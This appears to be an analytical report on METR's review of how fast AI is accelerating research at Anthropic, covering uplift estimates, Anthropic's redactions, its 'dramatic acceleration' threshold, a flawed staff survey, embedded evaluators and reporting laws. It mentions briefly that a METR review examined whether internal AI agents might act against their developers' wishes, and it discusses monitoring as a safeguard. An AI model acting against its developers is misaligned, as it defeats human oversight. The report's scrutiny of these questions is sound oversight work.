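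METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, meaning 80% of the increase in the rate of progress, not 80% of the research. Suppose progress used to run at a rate of 1 and now runs at 2. If AI supplied 80% of the increase, the rate without it would be 1.2, so AI makes progress 2/1.2, or about 1.67, times as fast. If progress had actually sped up by a factor of 1.3, the same share would put AI's effect at about 1.23, and if by a factor of 3, at about 2.14. The 80% is itself very uncertain, so the real range is wider.

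Staff gave much higher estimates in informal Slack polls. The Indian Express reports that users of the best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor.

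The rule of thumb that Kwa used for Anthropic's code output converts a twelvefold uplift into progress about 3.9 times as fast, which is above METR's range. Either the staff overestimated their uplift, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did, or something else limited the company's progress.

In the interviews, staff said AI sped up research mostly by assisting people. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life". So even if the pace really has doubled, the company is still at the second degree of self-improvement, where people direct the work.

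### Tasks that are easy to check

All of this concerns what METR calls well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR contrasts them with "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Models might improve twice as fast at well-specified tasks but much less at messy ones.

METR also says it may have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently risen further, the index has at times understated the growth in real-world effects, and automating more research tasks could add to the pace. It saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times in eleven weeks as more detailed information arrived, and it has little confidence in that finding.

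### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could say that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on that material. The redactions removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had seen but could not describe key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of the bottlenecks and forecasts.

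METR writes that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. Zvi thinks METR is implying that the private case is stronger than the published one. That may be right, since the private evidence changed sceptics' minds, but it could also be weaker than it sounds, since its readers interpret it in different ways.

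Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. But McCandlish argued that an exact account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, worsening the risks that worry METR. McCandlish said Anthropic was still weighing the decision and planned to publish its own analysis.

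The roadmap argument is a reasonable case for withholding some of the material. If a developer disclosed that most of the gain came from one stage of training, rivals would learn where to put their people. The argument is a weaker reason to withhold a total, such as how much more efficient the algorithms had become overall.

It also applies only to readers who might pass the information to a competitor. Zvi wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get a report, and urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version. Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* reports similar demands that at least Congress should see the full version. If lawmakers or a second group of reviewers read it in confidence, rivals would learn nothing. Neither of McCandlish's two reasons is an argument against that, unless Anthropic doubts that such readers could keep a secret.

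METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic's published figure of about 6% for safety work therefore still has no outside confirmation.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold

During the same visit, METR could compare Anthropic's public statements from August with what it had written privately. Under its safety policy, Anthropic plans to have specific protections in place by the time its pace of progress doubles, a threshold it calls "dramatic acceleration". These include making its models harder to steal and monitoring all activity in its AI development.

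In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

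"Not yet 2" is literally true of 1.97, but 1.97 is within 1.5% of 2, and the uncertainty in any such estimate is many times larger than that. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

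METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the assessment as her colleagues' work, went further and wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed.

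The answer depends partly on what counts as AI's contribution. If progress has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.67, which is short of 2. If the threshold concerns the total pace, Anthropic is roughly at it. Because the threshold needs so much interpretation, the company applying it has a good deal of freedom. Readers learned how close the August decision had been only because METR could read both versions.

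### The survey of 16 people

METR had already reviewed a case of this kind. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Most of the company's automated tests had become too easy for Opus, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

For METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied the survey questions, a private supplement, some results from its monitoring for acceleration and a summary of its conversations with respondents. METR also had material from a previous review, including five passages missing from the public report and answers to more than two dozen questions. This evidence was selected to support an argument Anthropic had already written. In the autumn, by contrast, METR could investigate the underlying question.

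The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools. The lowest answer available to the 16 people surveyed was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 1%, so no number of "unlikely" answers could establish that the risk was very low.

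Five people at first gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed Opus met the threshold. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them. But the company followed up only on answers that implied more risk, so anyone who had mistakenly underestimated the model did not get the same chance to reconsider. Anthropic also told people in the survey's title and opening that it would use the survey to rule the threshold in or out, and the table with the main question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

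METR also found that one of the five had never directly answered the main question, even after the follow-up. The accurate result was 15 people who put the chance below 50% and one missing answer. The error was small, but nobody could have found it from the published report. METR caught it by asking for the records behind the summary.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence from outside the report. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible account of it automating a dangerous field of research. On Anthropic's original evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. An unreleased model has no record of public use to make up for gaps in the developer's evidence.

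METR published two versions of the review in May 2026. In the first, it assessed Anthropic's report as it stood on 27 April, and in the second it allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. The second version dropped the complaint about the miscounted answer and a minor complaint that the word "modest" was missing from the description of the harness improvements. METR kept its objections to the survey's design and to the overall argument because rewording the report could not fix them.

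METR recommended a larger survey with more neutral wording and more finely graded answer options. It also recommended that Anthropic track algorithmic efficiency and research spending. By the autumn METR was working with internal data on both, though Anthropic kept most of the useful detail out of the public report.

Anthropic redacted more when it had less formal control over publication. For the May review, it had a general right to veto publication, which METR wanted to end in future, but it redacted nothing. In November, METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted heavily. How much a company has to lose from the particular evidence is a better guide to what it will withhold than its formal rights are. The May review dealt mostly with the quality of a survey, while the November assessment dealt with how Anthropic improves its models.

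For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR compared redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report and judged the redactions justified on balance. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That review examined whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes, which a company can discuss openly without explaining how it trains its models.

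### Evaluators who stay

An eleven-week review covers only one period, and the company decides whether there will be another review. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both set up longer arrangements. McCandlish described Anthropic's as separate from the acceleration study.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had received access much like an employee's and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

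OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for embedded assessments, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

Evaluators who are present all year can see tests that a company runs but never reports, which would address selective reporting. They can also follow a measurement over time instead of receiving its history from the people they are reviewing. How much the public gains depends on what "narrow" means in practice. If Anthropic may remove anything that could help a rival go faster, the next report on acceleration could lose as much material as the last one did. A delay does less harm to a historical study than to a warning about a model that staff are already using.

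Because METR takes part in both arrangements, its staff can apply the same standards to two companies, and they have seen enough internal data to know what to ask for. But a mistake in METR's methods would affect the main outside check on both companies. Involving other organisations at OpenAI reduces this reliance on METR, provided at least two of them examine the same question. METR also depends on companies for access and free model use.

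### Audits and reporting duties

Some checks can be done without working inside a company. Epoch AI has begun an initiative to audit benchmarks, and such audits would be useful for AECI because it relies mostly on Anthropic's own tests, which METR reports are increasingly saturated. An auditor with confidential access to the tasks could look for faulty questions and graders, and judge whether the remaining hard tests are sound enough to support AECI's recent slope.

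An audit can't help when a company reports nothing. RAND, a US research organisation, found no systematic reporting of progress in automating AI research. OpenAI has called for a legal duty to report indicators of RSI, which would fill this gap and would be most useful if it also standardised the definitions. Anthropic publishes the share of its research that Claude leads, while OpenAI publishes the success rate on tasks its researchers delegate, so the two figures can't be compared.

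Existing laws cover related risks but don't directly address this subject. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of those risks. They may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but must describe the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. The Act doesn't name any measure of research automation that developers must report.

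The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. But the Act exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market, so it is unclear how far the duties apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research. Three such models account for much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

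A confidential report to a regulator would avoid most of the harm that McCandlish fears from publication. Officials could compare companies and notice if a company's public statements were more reassuring than its private ones, though the public still could not check anything.

### A scale of checkability

The table arranges the main kinds of evidence by how much someone outside the company can verify.

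| Kind of evidence | What an outsider can check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bare number | Almost nothing | The 16.2-point rise in OpenAI's RSI index |
| Number with a method | Whether the method makes sense | The 26% of research that Claude leads |
| Reviewed argument | A reviewer checks evidence that the company selected | METR's May 2026 review |
| Reviewed records | A reviewer analyses internal data and interviews staff | METR's November 2026 assessment |
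| Outside test | An evaluator runs its own private tasks on a released model | The Vals RSI Index and TasteVal |
| Full outside re-run | Anyone who can pay can repeat the test | PostTrainBench, while the models remain available |

The November assessment is strong evidence for METR and weaker evidence for everyone else. Readers can follow how METR got from index scores to 1.9, and can see that other choices would have given a different answer. For the 80% figure, they have only the number and a few of the reasons behind it. The finding about training compute falls between these two, because its reasoning is public but its figures are not.

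Higher-ranked evidence is not always more relevant to RSI. Anyone can repeat a run of PostTrainBench, but it measures what an agent does to a small model in ten hours. A year of research at Anthropic can't be re-run without AI to see how fast it would have gone. The closest alternative would be for a second group, uninvolved in the first analysis, to make its own estimate from the same records before reading METR's.
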